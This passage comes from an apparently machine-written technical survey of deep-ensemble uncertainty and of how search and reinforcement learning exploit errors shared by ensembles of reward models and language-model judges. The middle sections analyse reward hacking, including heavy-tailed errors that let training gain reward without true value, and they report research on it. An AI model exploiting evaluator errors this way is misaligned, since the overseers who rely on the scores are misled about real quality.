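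Their evidence comes from comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow but accurate way to sample the posterior. In a simple regression problem with a gap in the data, 50 separately trained networks came close to a reference built from 5,000 such samples. Variational inference, which usually fits a normal distribution around a single peak, was overconfident in the gap. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, deep ensembles again matched the reference much better than variational inference did.

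Wilson and Izmailov treat the members as points for numerical integration and stress that these points need not be samples from the posterior. With only a handful of points, they would not even want exact samples, since some would be redundant. But well-chosen points can give the right average and the wrong spread. If a slope has posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 1, two members with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 have the right average and half the right standard deviation. The right average is not enough for a search, because acquisition rules depend on the spread, and Thompson sampling with a single member assumes that member is a draw from the posterior.

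### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

For very wide networks, theory gives the spread exactly. Before training, such a network is a random function $f_0$ drawn from a Gaussian process with a kernel $K$. During training each weight barely moves, so the network behaves like a linear model. A second kernel, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, then determines how fitting one measurement changes the prediction elsewhere. (It is the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to the weights, at two inputs.) If the network fits a single measurement $y_1$ at $x_1$ exactly, its prediction becomes

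$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\,\big(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\big).$$

This would be a draw from a Gaussian process posterior if $K$ and $\Theta$ were proportional. They generally are not, because $K$ is only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$, and training the earlier layers contributes the rest. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) starts from the observation that an ordinary deep ensemble does not sample from a posterior, however wide its members, because its initial functions vary too little to match the corrections that training makes.

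For example, suppose $K(x,x) = 1$ and $\Theta(x,x) = 2$ at every input. The table gives the variance at three new inputs after one measurement.

| New input | $K(x,x_1)$ | $\Theta(x,x_1)$ | Ordinary ensemble | Posterior with kernel $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Intermediate | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Remote | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The ordinary ensemble's variance is too small by a factor of 3.8 close to the data and by a factor of 2 far from it, so rescaling by a constant would not correct it.

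He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding to each member a fixed random function $\delta_k$ with covariance $\Theta - K$, much like the prior functions of Osband and colleagues. The engineer can produce this function by multiplying the network's gradient at its initial weights by a second random draw of weights, with the last layer's entries set to zero. Training must use squared loss, even for classification. If the measurements are noisy, each member also needs its own fresh noise on the outcomes and a penalty that pulls its weights towards their initial values. With these changes, each infinitely wide member is an exact draw from the posterior with kernel $\Theta$. A simpler option is to train only the last layer from random starting values, which gives draws from the posterior with kernel $K$, but the earlier layers learn nothing from the data.

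He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, the modification leaves the average prediction unchanged and never lowers the variance. Whether more caution helps depends on how far the test inputs are from the training data. When trained to predict flight delays from the first 700,000 records of 2008, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the flights that followed immediately, but better on flights much later in the year. He and colleagues also trained ten-member ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles' error rate was more than 15 percentage points lower than that of ordinary ensembles. The corresponding comparison with CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers showed no clear difference.

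The theory covers networks whose weights barely change during training, so they hardly adapt their features to the data. Much of the reason for using a neural network is that it can learn its own measure of similarity, which these networks hardly do.

### Disagreement as the effect of added capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give the main theoretical case for the rival account. They study random-feature models,

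$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\, \phi(\omega_i, x),$$

where training adjusts only the $\theta_i$. With $\phi(\omega,x) = \max(0, \omega^\top x)$, this is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights $\omega_i$ stay at their random initial values. There are more features than measurements, $D > N$, so many settings of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ finds the one with the smallest norm. All members see the same data and differ only in their random features.

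As $D$ grows, a single model approaches $k_x^\top K^{-1}y$, the mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the average product of the features at two inputs. The main theorem says that an infinite ensemble of members with a fixed $D > N$ makes exactly the same predictions as this one infinitely wide model, $h_\infty$. Disagreement, which is the average squared distance of the members from their mean, would then equal

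$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big],$$

or the expected squared change in a member's prediction if the engineer gave it unlimited capacity.

The equality is exact for Gaussian features, but the theorem is stated for a much broader class, for which it can fail. Suppose there is one measurement, $y = 1$, and two equally likely kinds of feature. One kind equals 1 at both the measured input and a new input, and the other equals 2 at the measured input and 0 at the new one. These features satisfy the theorem's conditions. The infinitely wide model predicts 0.20 at the new input. A member with two features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0, and the average over members is 0.35. With ten features per member, the average is 0.22. With 200, the number in many of the paper's experiments, the average is within about 0.001 of the infinite-width prediction, while the members' standard deviation is about 0.02.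 The theorem is therefore best treated as an approximation whose error shrinks roughly as $1/D$, which is accurate enough for wide members to support the capacity reading.

With Gaussian features, both readings hold at once. Dern and colleagues show that the disagreement is then

$$\sigma^2(x)\,\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{D-N-1},$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the Gaussian process's posterior variance. The fraction is the same at every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Gaussian process does. The scale depends on the width, however. With 96 measurements, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides the members' standard deviation by 4.3, although the data have not changed. An engineer who tuned the penalty weight $\beta$ in a pessimistic score for one width would have to tune it again for another.

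Earlier theory mostly assumed Gaussian features, which amounts to assuming that disagreement behaves like Gaussian process uncertainty. Features in real networks are more constrained. When inputs have few dimensions, a feature's values at the measured inputs can determine its $\omega_i$, and therefore its value at every other input. Under the Gaussian assumption, part of that value is independent of the values at the measured inputs. Without the assumption, the ratio between disagreement and $\sigma^2(x)$ can vary from input to input. In an experiment with six measurements and 200 $\max(0,\omega^\top x)$ features, disagreement and $\sigma^2(x)$ differed substantially across the input range.

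Dern and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on 12,000 records of California house prices. An ensemble's predictions differed considerably from those of one large network when the members were small, and much less once the members had more capacity than data. The transition was less sharp than with random features. Ensembles of three-layer networks, 256 units wide, had nearly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. These results support the claim about average predictions, but the comparison with Gaussian process variance used random-feature models.

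How far the capacity reading applies to trained networks depends on their starting weights. In Dern and colleagues' model, every $\theta_i$ starts at zero, so all members predict zero everywhere before training, and their disagreement after training vanishes as $D$ grows. If the $\theta_i$ start at random values instead, each member keeps part of its initial random function wherever the data do not correct it, so even very wide members disagree. This is the last-layer case that He and colleagues describe, in which members are posterior draws. Ordinary networks have finite width and random initial output weights, so both should contribute to their disagreement.

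Bootstrapping adds another source of disagreement that the theorem does not cover. Infinitely wide members trained on different resamples would still differ, because each resample omits different measurements. Random positive weights would not have this effect in this setting, because a model that fits every point exactly has zero loss under any weights, and gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution whatever the weights. Dirichlet weights can therefore create disagreement only if something prevents an exact fit, such as a penalty on the weights or early stopping. This may help explain why Jain and Bates, who used Dirichlet weights, found that random seeds contributed more than the reweighting.

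### One larger network in place of an ensemble

Trained image classifiers provide more direct evidence for the capacity reading. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network of a similar design and four times the width. Both had a Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the true label, of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that classifiers find harder.

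The two approaches also helped on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

An identity connects this result to disagreement. Under squared error, the members' average error equals the ensemble's error plus the disagreement. The five predictions for sequence B have mean 1.0 and disagreement 0.29. If the true brightness were 0, the members' average squared error would be 1.29 and the ensemble's would be 1.00. Disagreement therefore equals the reduction in error from averaging, and the correlations imply that it also predicts the gain from a larger network. It gives no information about the ensemble's remaining error, which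 is 1.00 in this example.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement responds to unfamiliar data independently of how unsure each member is. Members disagree more on shifted images, but each network is also less confident on them. Among images on which the members were equally unsure on average, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted data. In an example the researchers worked out, exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on shifted data even after such an adjustment for average uncertainty. They conclude that ensemble members should not be interpreted as true posterior samples, but leave open whether an ensemble usefully approximates Bayesian averaging.

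This matters less for design, where the network predicts brightness. A classifier reports probabilities and so expresses some uncertainty by itself, but one larger network trained to predict brightness could match the ensemble's average prediction and still give the search no $\sigma(x)$. Even for classification, Abe and colleagues regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve accuracy, since finding a single network that performs as well can be difficult.

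High disagreement is a reason for distrust under either reading. If five networks fit the data equally well and give five different predictions for a sequence, at most one is right. Low disagreement suggests on the Bayesian reading that the data determine the answer, but on the capacity reading it shows only that a larger network of the same kind would predict much the same thing, which could still be wrong. The capacity reading seems safer for ordinary ensembles, because the exact Bayesian results need changes to training that few engineers make, and in the tests on trained classifiers, disagreement did not respond to unfamiliar data as a posterior's would.

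### Forcing members to disagree

Low disagreement can be misleading, but training the members to disagree more often lowers accuracy when the networks are large. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 574 ensembles, trained with four versions of a loss term that rewards or penalises differences between members' predictions. Rewarding differences improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, a strong reward cut the accuracy of a three-member ensemble from 71.5% to 70.2%.

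Their explanation is that large classifiers are usually confident and correct. If three members each give the right class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. Lowering one member to 0.5 reduces the average to 0.82. The training term cannot single out the images that the ensemble would get wrong, so most of the added disagreement falls on images it would have classified correctly. Small networks make more mistakes, so an ensemble of them benefits more when its members make different ones.

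This reasoning does not apply in the same way to a learned objective that predicts a number, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensembles of large regression networks can benefit from the diversity reward. Their classification results fit the poor record of bootstrapping on clean image data, since bootstrapping also makes members more diverse but makes each one worse. In a separate comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, they found that more accurate members helped more than mixing architectures, even though the more accurate members disagreed less.

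### Uncertainty from a single network

Researchers have looked for ways to get a spread of predictions with less computation than training several full networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) classifies these methods by how they produce the spread and by how much of the network they vary.

Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during both training and prediction. Repeated predictions for the same input therefore differ, and their variance serves as the uncertainty estimate.

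A Bayesian last layer keeps every earlier layer fixed after training and treats only the final weights as uncertain. If $\psi(x)$ is the vector of features that the last layer receives, the Laplace approximation gives the prediction a variance of

$$\psi(x)^\top H^{-1} \psi(x),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, including the penalty on large weights, with respect to the final weights. The result resembles a Gaussian process that uses the network's own features as its measure of similarity. It needs no retraining, but it cannot register a difference that the features ignore. If a strange protein sequence happens to produce the same features as a measured one, it gets the same uncertainty.

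BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives member $i$ the matrix $W \circ r_i s_i^\top$, which multiplies each row and each column of $W$ by a learned factor. A 512-by-512 layer needs about 1.05 million weights for four separate members but about 266,000 for four BatchEnsemble members, which is 1.6% more than for a single network.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a random picture of a house number as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image.

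| Method | Calibration error, ordinary images | Calibration error, heavily corrupted images | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 |

The deep ensemble did best on all three measures, but on corrupted images even its confidence was off by about 20 percentage points. Dropout improved calibration but not detection. BatchEnsemble performed almost the same as a single network. Its members barely disagreed, even on house numbers, and in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits their weights were almost identical. Zamyatin and colleagues trained smaller networks for less time than BatchEnsemble's inventors did, so the method may do better at larger scale. Detecting house numbers is also easier than detecting errors on inputs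 that resemble the training data.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tests the last-layer method. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, a single model had a calibration error of 0.033. A Bayesian last layer reduced this to 0.016 and dropout to 0.014. An ensemble of two reached 0.015, so a Bayesian last layer improved calibration about as much as a second network did, with much less computation. An ensemble of five reached 0.008. In ensembles of ten or more, however, giving each member its own last-layer posterior generally made predictions on familiar data worse, although it slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar data.

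Other methods use a single pass through one network to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they rate full ensembles as the strongest option overall.

Most of these comparisons concern classification, and the one regression task in Jordahn and colleagues' study gave a different result. The networks predicted an energy for each small molecule, along with a noise variance. Using five networks instead of one cut the average error by 30% but raised calibration error from 0.051 to 0.116. A single network with a Bayesian last layer had a calibration error of 0.047 but did not improve accuracy.

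The identity for squared error suggests why. Suppose each member is well calibrated, with a stated variance $s^2$ equal to its average squared error, and let $d$ be the disagreement. The ensemble's squared error is then $s^2 - d$, but the usual formula gives it a variance of $s^2 + d$, so its intervals are too wide. An engineer can correct the total by rescaling it on held-out molecules, but this would not show whether $d$, the part a search should use, is larger for the molecules with the worst predictions.

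## How search exploits errors that the members share

Suppose all five members of an ensemble predict nearly the same high brightness for a sequence that turns out to be dim. Averaging their predictions does not correct this error. A search for the highest mean prediction will favour such sequences, because the optimiser's curse applies to an ensemble's mean as well as to a single model. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive how much a search can gain from errors of this kind and how the errors relate to disagreement. They study language models that score other models' answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble.

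### Shared and individual error

Suppose the engineer draws candidate sequences from a fixed distribution, and member $j$'s error on a candidate is $e_j = c + u_j$. The shared error $c$ is the same for all members, and the individual errors $u_j$ are independent of $c$ and of each other. These errors all average zero over the candidates; a constant offset in a member's predictions would not matter, because it would raise every candidate's score equally. If each $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the shared error has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each individual error has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

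Averaging $J$ members leaves $c$ as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by $J$. The mean error $\bar e$ therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/J$, so the effective ensemble size is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

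At $\rho = 0.5$, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members cannot raise this number above two. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to nine language models used as judges and finds 2.0 to 2.4 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.44. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models choose between two answers and their errors are equally correlated, even the best way of combining infinitely many of them generally leaves some errors.

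For the disagreement $D$, averaging the earlier identity for squared error over the candidates gives $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \mathbb{E}[D]$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

The table shows the result for five members with $\sigma = 1$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.00 |
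| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

Each member is equally accurate in every row. As $\rho$ rises, the members agree more and their mean becomes less accurate. At $\rho = 0.9$ the mean is typically off by 0.96, while the members typically differ from it by only 0.28.

The middle row is close to an ideal case. If the members were exact draws from a correct posterior, the truth would behave like one more draw from the same distribution, with variance $v$. Each member's error would be the difference between two draws, with variance $2v$. Half of this variance would come from the truth, which all the members' errors share, so $\rho$ would be 0.5. In a large ensemble, disagreement would then equal the variance of the ensemble mean's error. When $\rho$ is above 0.5, disagreement understates that variance even in a large ensemble.

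Members share errors partly because they share data. In a deep ensemble, every network fits the same 96 measurements, so a large error in one measurement can affect them all. Bootstrapping does not remove this error. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the resampled slopes average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.27. If the true slope is 1.27, the ensemble's mean slope is 0.27 too low, however many resamples the engineer adds. The spread of the resampled slopes estimates the likely size of this shared error, but not its direction.

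### A bound on what search can gain

Now the engineer scores $K$ candidates and picks the one with the highest mean prediction. Its overestimate cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ mean errors. Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The expected overestimate is then at most

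$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where the logarithm is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any $\lambda > 0$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of $\lambda$ times each error. Each term in that sum averages at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the largest error averages at most $\log K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$ makes the two terms equal and gives the bound. The argument doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent, so it covers similar sequences that one model misjudges in similar ways.

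With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 candidates, the bound is 3.03 for a single model. Five members with $\rho = 0.5$ lower it to 2.35, and infinitely many would lower it only to 2.15. At $\rho = 0.9$, five members give 2.91 and infinitely many give 2.88. Searching more candidates raises the bound again, and for five members with $\rho = 0.5$ it returns to 3.03 at about 2,200 candidates.

These figures are upper limits. If the errors are independent and normal and the candidates are equally good, the average overestimate is 2.5 for one model and 1.9 for the five members, and it is smaller still when the candidates differ in true value. The next table uses the opening section's formulas for normally distributed true values, with a standard deviation of 1 and $\rho = 0.5$. On average, the best of the 100 candidates has a true value of 2.51.

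| Ensemble | Overestimate of the chosen candidate | True value of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five members | 1.19 | 1.98 |
| Infinitely many members | 1.02 | 2.05 |

An ensemble of five members cuts the overestimate by a third but raises the true value of the chosen design by only 12%, so it does more to correct the engineer's expectations than to improve the design.

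Afrin and Shihab also bound the regret, the true value lost by not choosing the best candidate. The chosen candidate scores at least as high as the best one, so the regret is at most the chosen candidate's error minus the best candidate's error. The expected regret is then at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$, or 4.70 for the five members, compared with an average of 0.53 in the table. In their simulations with normal errors, which covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average regret never exceeded 12% of its bound, while the average overestimate reached 56% of its bound.

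Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general result that explains some of this slack. The bias in a selected estimate is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how much the noise determines the choice. For the best of $K$ equally good candidates, $I = \log K$. If one candidate is far better than the rest, noise hardly affects the choice and $I$ is close to zero. Choosing at random among the top ten of 100 reduces $I$ to $\log 10$, which lowers the single-model bound from 3.03 to 2.15, though it also gives up some true value.

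### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

To use the bound, the engineer needs $v$, and therefore the size of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that this size cannot be determined from the members' predictions. Take any function $h(x)$ that averages zero over the candidates, add it to the true brightness, and subtract it from every member's error. This changes the shared error but leaves every prediction and disagreement the same. For example, five predictions between 1.9 and 2.1 are compatible with a true brightness of 2 and with a true brightness of 0. Adding members trained in the same way does not help, because their predictions are also compatible with both values.

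*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on 6 of 198 science questions, four language models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. It counts four of these as genuine errors and traces each to a convention or shortcut that the models shared.

Only outside information can separate agreement on a correct answer from agreement on a shared error. That information may be an assumption about how errors arise or a logical relation between inputs. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. It separates the quality of an answer from influences that affect several judges, without labelled answers, but its proof assumes that those influences have a particular structure. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) takes the second, giving pairs of language models contradictory claims such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61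 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the paper's data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved errors in 2% to 11%. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are then consistent. An engineer predicting brightness could use a similar check only where the true values must satisfy some known relation.

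Measuring new sequences is more direct, although measurement noise can look like shared error. Suppose the mean error has variance 0.60 and the laboratory's noise has variance 0.25. The average squared difference between prediction and measurement is then 0.85. The extra 0.25 looks like an error common to all the members because they are all compared with the same noisy value. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to measure each sequence twice. The engineer subtracts each measurement from the prediction, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over many sequences. If the two measurements have independent noise, the noise averages out and the result is 0.60. This estimate applies to the kind of sequence measured, and may be far too low for the sequences that the search finds.

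Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in using different kinds of model to reduce shared error. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 language models from five families. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The same fall in correlation would lower the search bound for five members by about 9%.

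### When a penalty for disagreement still helps

The penalty in a pessimistic score is $\beta$ times the members' standard deviation, which does not measure the error they share. The penalty can still protect a search if disagreement and shared error tend to be large at the same inputs.

In the opening section's example, the pool has 50 close sequences (true value 1, single-model error standard deviation 0.5) and 50 remote ones (true value 0, standard deviation 2). With five members and $\rho = 0.5$ in both groups, the highest mean prediction averages 1.9 among the close sequences and 3.5 among the remote ones, so an unpenalised search usually picks a remote one. The members typically differ from their mean by 0.32 in the close group and 1.26 in the remote group. When $\beta$ times these differences is subtracted as a penalty, the close group scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.7.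 At $\rho = 0.9$, $\beta$ has to exceed 5.3. The engineer cannot tell from the predictions which value of $\beta$ is needed.

Now suppose that the members share all of the extra error in the remote group, so that individual errors are the same size in both groups. Disagreement is then also equal, so the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and the search returns a remote sequence at any $\beta$.

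There is reason to expect members to disagree more where their shared error is larger. A bootstrap is meant to make disagreement match the error that limited data cause in the full fit, and all the members share that error. In the random-feature models of Dern and colleagues, with Gaussian features, disagreement is exactly proportional to the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ of the corresponding Gaussian process. If that process is the right prior, $\sigma^2(x)$ is also the variance of the shared error. With 96 measurements, disagreement averages about 93% of this variance for members with 200 features, but only 5% for members with 2,000.

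Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested the pattern on ten networks trained with different random seeds to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. Discarding the tenth of predictions with the most disagreement cut the typical error of the rest to 29% of its original size. Discarding the tenth with the largest actual errors would have cut it to 14%. High disagreement was therefore a good sign of a large error.

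The size of the disagreement was much less reliable. If the true flow behaved like an eleventh member, the error would match the disagreement after a small correction for ensemble size. The error was 2.1 times the size this predicts for the lowest tenth of predicted flows and 4.3 times for the highest. If shared error accounted for all of the excess, $\rho$ would be about 0.83 and 0.95, but some of the excess must come from noise in the flow measurements. Each time the disagreement doubled, the error grew by a factor of about 2.5, so any fixed $\beta$ that is right for moderate disagreement is too small for high disagreement.

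This result is less reassuring for a search, for two reasons. First, ranking days by predicted flow alone reduced the error to 35%, almost as much as ranking them by disagreement did. Much of the signal therefore came from high flows being hard to predict. Second, a forecaster doesn't choose which days to predict, whereas a pessimistic search looks for inputs with a high prediction and low disagreement. The search can therefore find inputs where the members agree on an overestimate, even if such inputs are rare in a forecasting test.

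### Tests with reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of up to five reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's outputs. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and about 3% of its answers were correct. The researchers used 200 problems to fit and calibrate the scoring rules and 120 to test them. They could check each chosen answer without another learned judge because mathematics answers are either right or wrong.

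Compared with the average single model, the mean of all five models reduced the overestimate of the selected answer by 0.107 on the calibrated scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It raised the share of problems with a correct selection by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts.

The table compares six ways of using the scores. In 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Covariance weighting gives each model a non-negative weight, chosen to minimise the estimated variance of the combined error.

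| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest member's score | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

The two pessimistic rules solved one more problem than the plain mean. No rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain, but there were so few correct answers to find that the test could easily have missed a useful difference.

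An earlier audit by the same researchers suggests how strongly such models' errors overlap. Four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.55. Going from one model to four reduced the overestimate more than it reduced regret. With one answer generator, the overestimate fell from 1.19 to 0.80 and regret from 1.80 to 1.62. With another, the overestimate fell from 1.27 to 0.69 and regret from 1.72 to 1.45. But the audit measured quality with another reward model, and any noise in that model's scores would make the effective size look too small. It also tested only one set of four models, so the improvement may partly reflect which models were in the set.

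The researchers also tried to derive a guarantee for the mathematics problems from the theory, without assuming sub-Gaussian errors. They used 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance, and the guaranteed limits were no tighter than the range of the scores in any of 855 combinations of models, rules and search lengths. They estimate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs.

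### Gradient search and reinforcement learning

The bound assumes that candidates come from a distribution over which the mean error averages zero. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to propose later candidates, provided that each new error still averages zero and has light tails given the search's history. Hill climbing is likely to violate this condition, because once it has moved to an overestimated sequence, the neighbours it tries next tend to be overestimated too.

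Gradient ascent can far exceed the bound. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers, each with a standard normal distribution among ordinary candidates, so a typical candidate lies at distance 10 from the centre. Let the shared error be a linear function with standard deviation 1 over these candidates, and let the true objective be an equally steep linear function in a perpendicular direction. The gradient of the prediction then points midway between the two. Following it to distance 10 gives an input that is no further from the centre than a typical candidate but has a shared error of 7.1. By the bound, a search through random candidates would need at least 70 billion of them to reach that error on average. The true value also rises by 7.1 in this example, but real objectives such as brightness eventually level off, and a learned function may not level off in the same place. Averaging more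 members cancels the slopes of their individual errors but leaves the slope of the shared error unchanged.

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution by training a language model to produce outputs that score higher. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound for this case that replaces $\log K$ with the model's drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting model. Applied to an ensemble's mean error, the bound limits the increase in average error from training to at most $\sqrt{2v \cdot \text{drift}}$. Picking the best of $n$ outputs has a drift of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for 100 outputs, which tightens the bound for the five members from 2.35 to 2.08. A drift of 10 corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000 outputs and allows an error of 3.5.

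This bound holds only if the error has light tails over everything the starting model could produce, including outputs too improbable to appear in any test sample. Suppose the error is zero except on one output in a million, where it is 1,000. The variance is 1, as in the examples above. If training raises the probability of that output to 1%, the drift is only 0.08, but the average error rises to 10. A sub-Gaussian error with the same variance could rise by at most 0.4. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can obtain arbitrarily high reward with no gain in true value, even under a penalty on drift. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so current systems may not usually fail this way.

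Even with light tails, the members may not stay calibrated during training. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can move a model towards outputs for which the scores are no longer calibrated, and their guarantee does not cover this. Training can also amplify a modest shared error. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or admit ignorance, using other language models as judges. With a strict acceptance threshold, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. The trained models then declined to answer most such questions, including many whose answers the judges would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this, because they tended to reject the same correct answers.

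## Choosing new measurements: ensembles and Gaussian processes on continuous inputs

A closed-loop search corrects the model's overestimates by taking measurements where they occur, but it may never measure a region that the model underestimates. The members of an ensemble therefore need to make different predictions where data are scarce, whereas a Gaussian process automatically becomes more uncertain there. In direct comparisons on continuous inputs, plain ensembles have mostly done worse than Gaussian processes. Ensembles have done better than Gaussian processes when engineers built knowledge of the problem into the networks.

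### One round of search

Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Bayesian Optimization of Scientific Problems with High-Dimensional Structure*, searched for a nanoparticle that scatters orange light strongly and other visible light weakly. The particle has a silica core and five shells, so the input is a list of six lengths, each between 30 and 70 nanometres. A physics calculation gives the true score. In one round of search with a Gaussian process, the engineer

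1. chooses the kernel's length-scales, which set how far an input must move before the function values at the old and new inputs become nearly unrelated,
2. computes the mean and variance at any candidate from the formulas given earlier,
3. looks for the candidate with the highest expected improvement,
4. measures that candidate and adds the result to the data.

In step 1, engineers usually pick the length-scales that make the existing measurements most probable, often with a prior that favours some values over others.

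With an ensemble, training the networks replaces the first two steps. Retraining ten networks from scratch each round is slow, so Kim and colleagues continued training from the previous round's weights for ten passes through the data. They started each round with a high learning rate and lowered it to zero, which lets the networks leave their old minima. Continued training could produce poor searches without this schedule. Retraining from scratch still did better on some tasks, even when the schedule was used.

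Expected improvement then needs no formula for the normal distribution. The engineer can average over the members directly:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max\big(\mu_m(x) - f^*,\, 0\big).$$

For the five predictions given earlier for sequences A and B, with a best measured value of 1.0, this gives 0.20 for A and 0.22 for B. The normal formula gave 0.20 and 0.24, so B scores higher under both. Later in the search, if the best measured value is 1.9, no member predicts an improvement for either sequence, so A and B both score zero, while the normal formula still gives B about 0.02. With five or ten members, large parts of the input space can be tied at zero. Fitting a normal distribution to the members' predictions breaks the ties, but the choice then depends more on whether the members disagree by the right amount.

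### A broad comparison of surrogates

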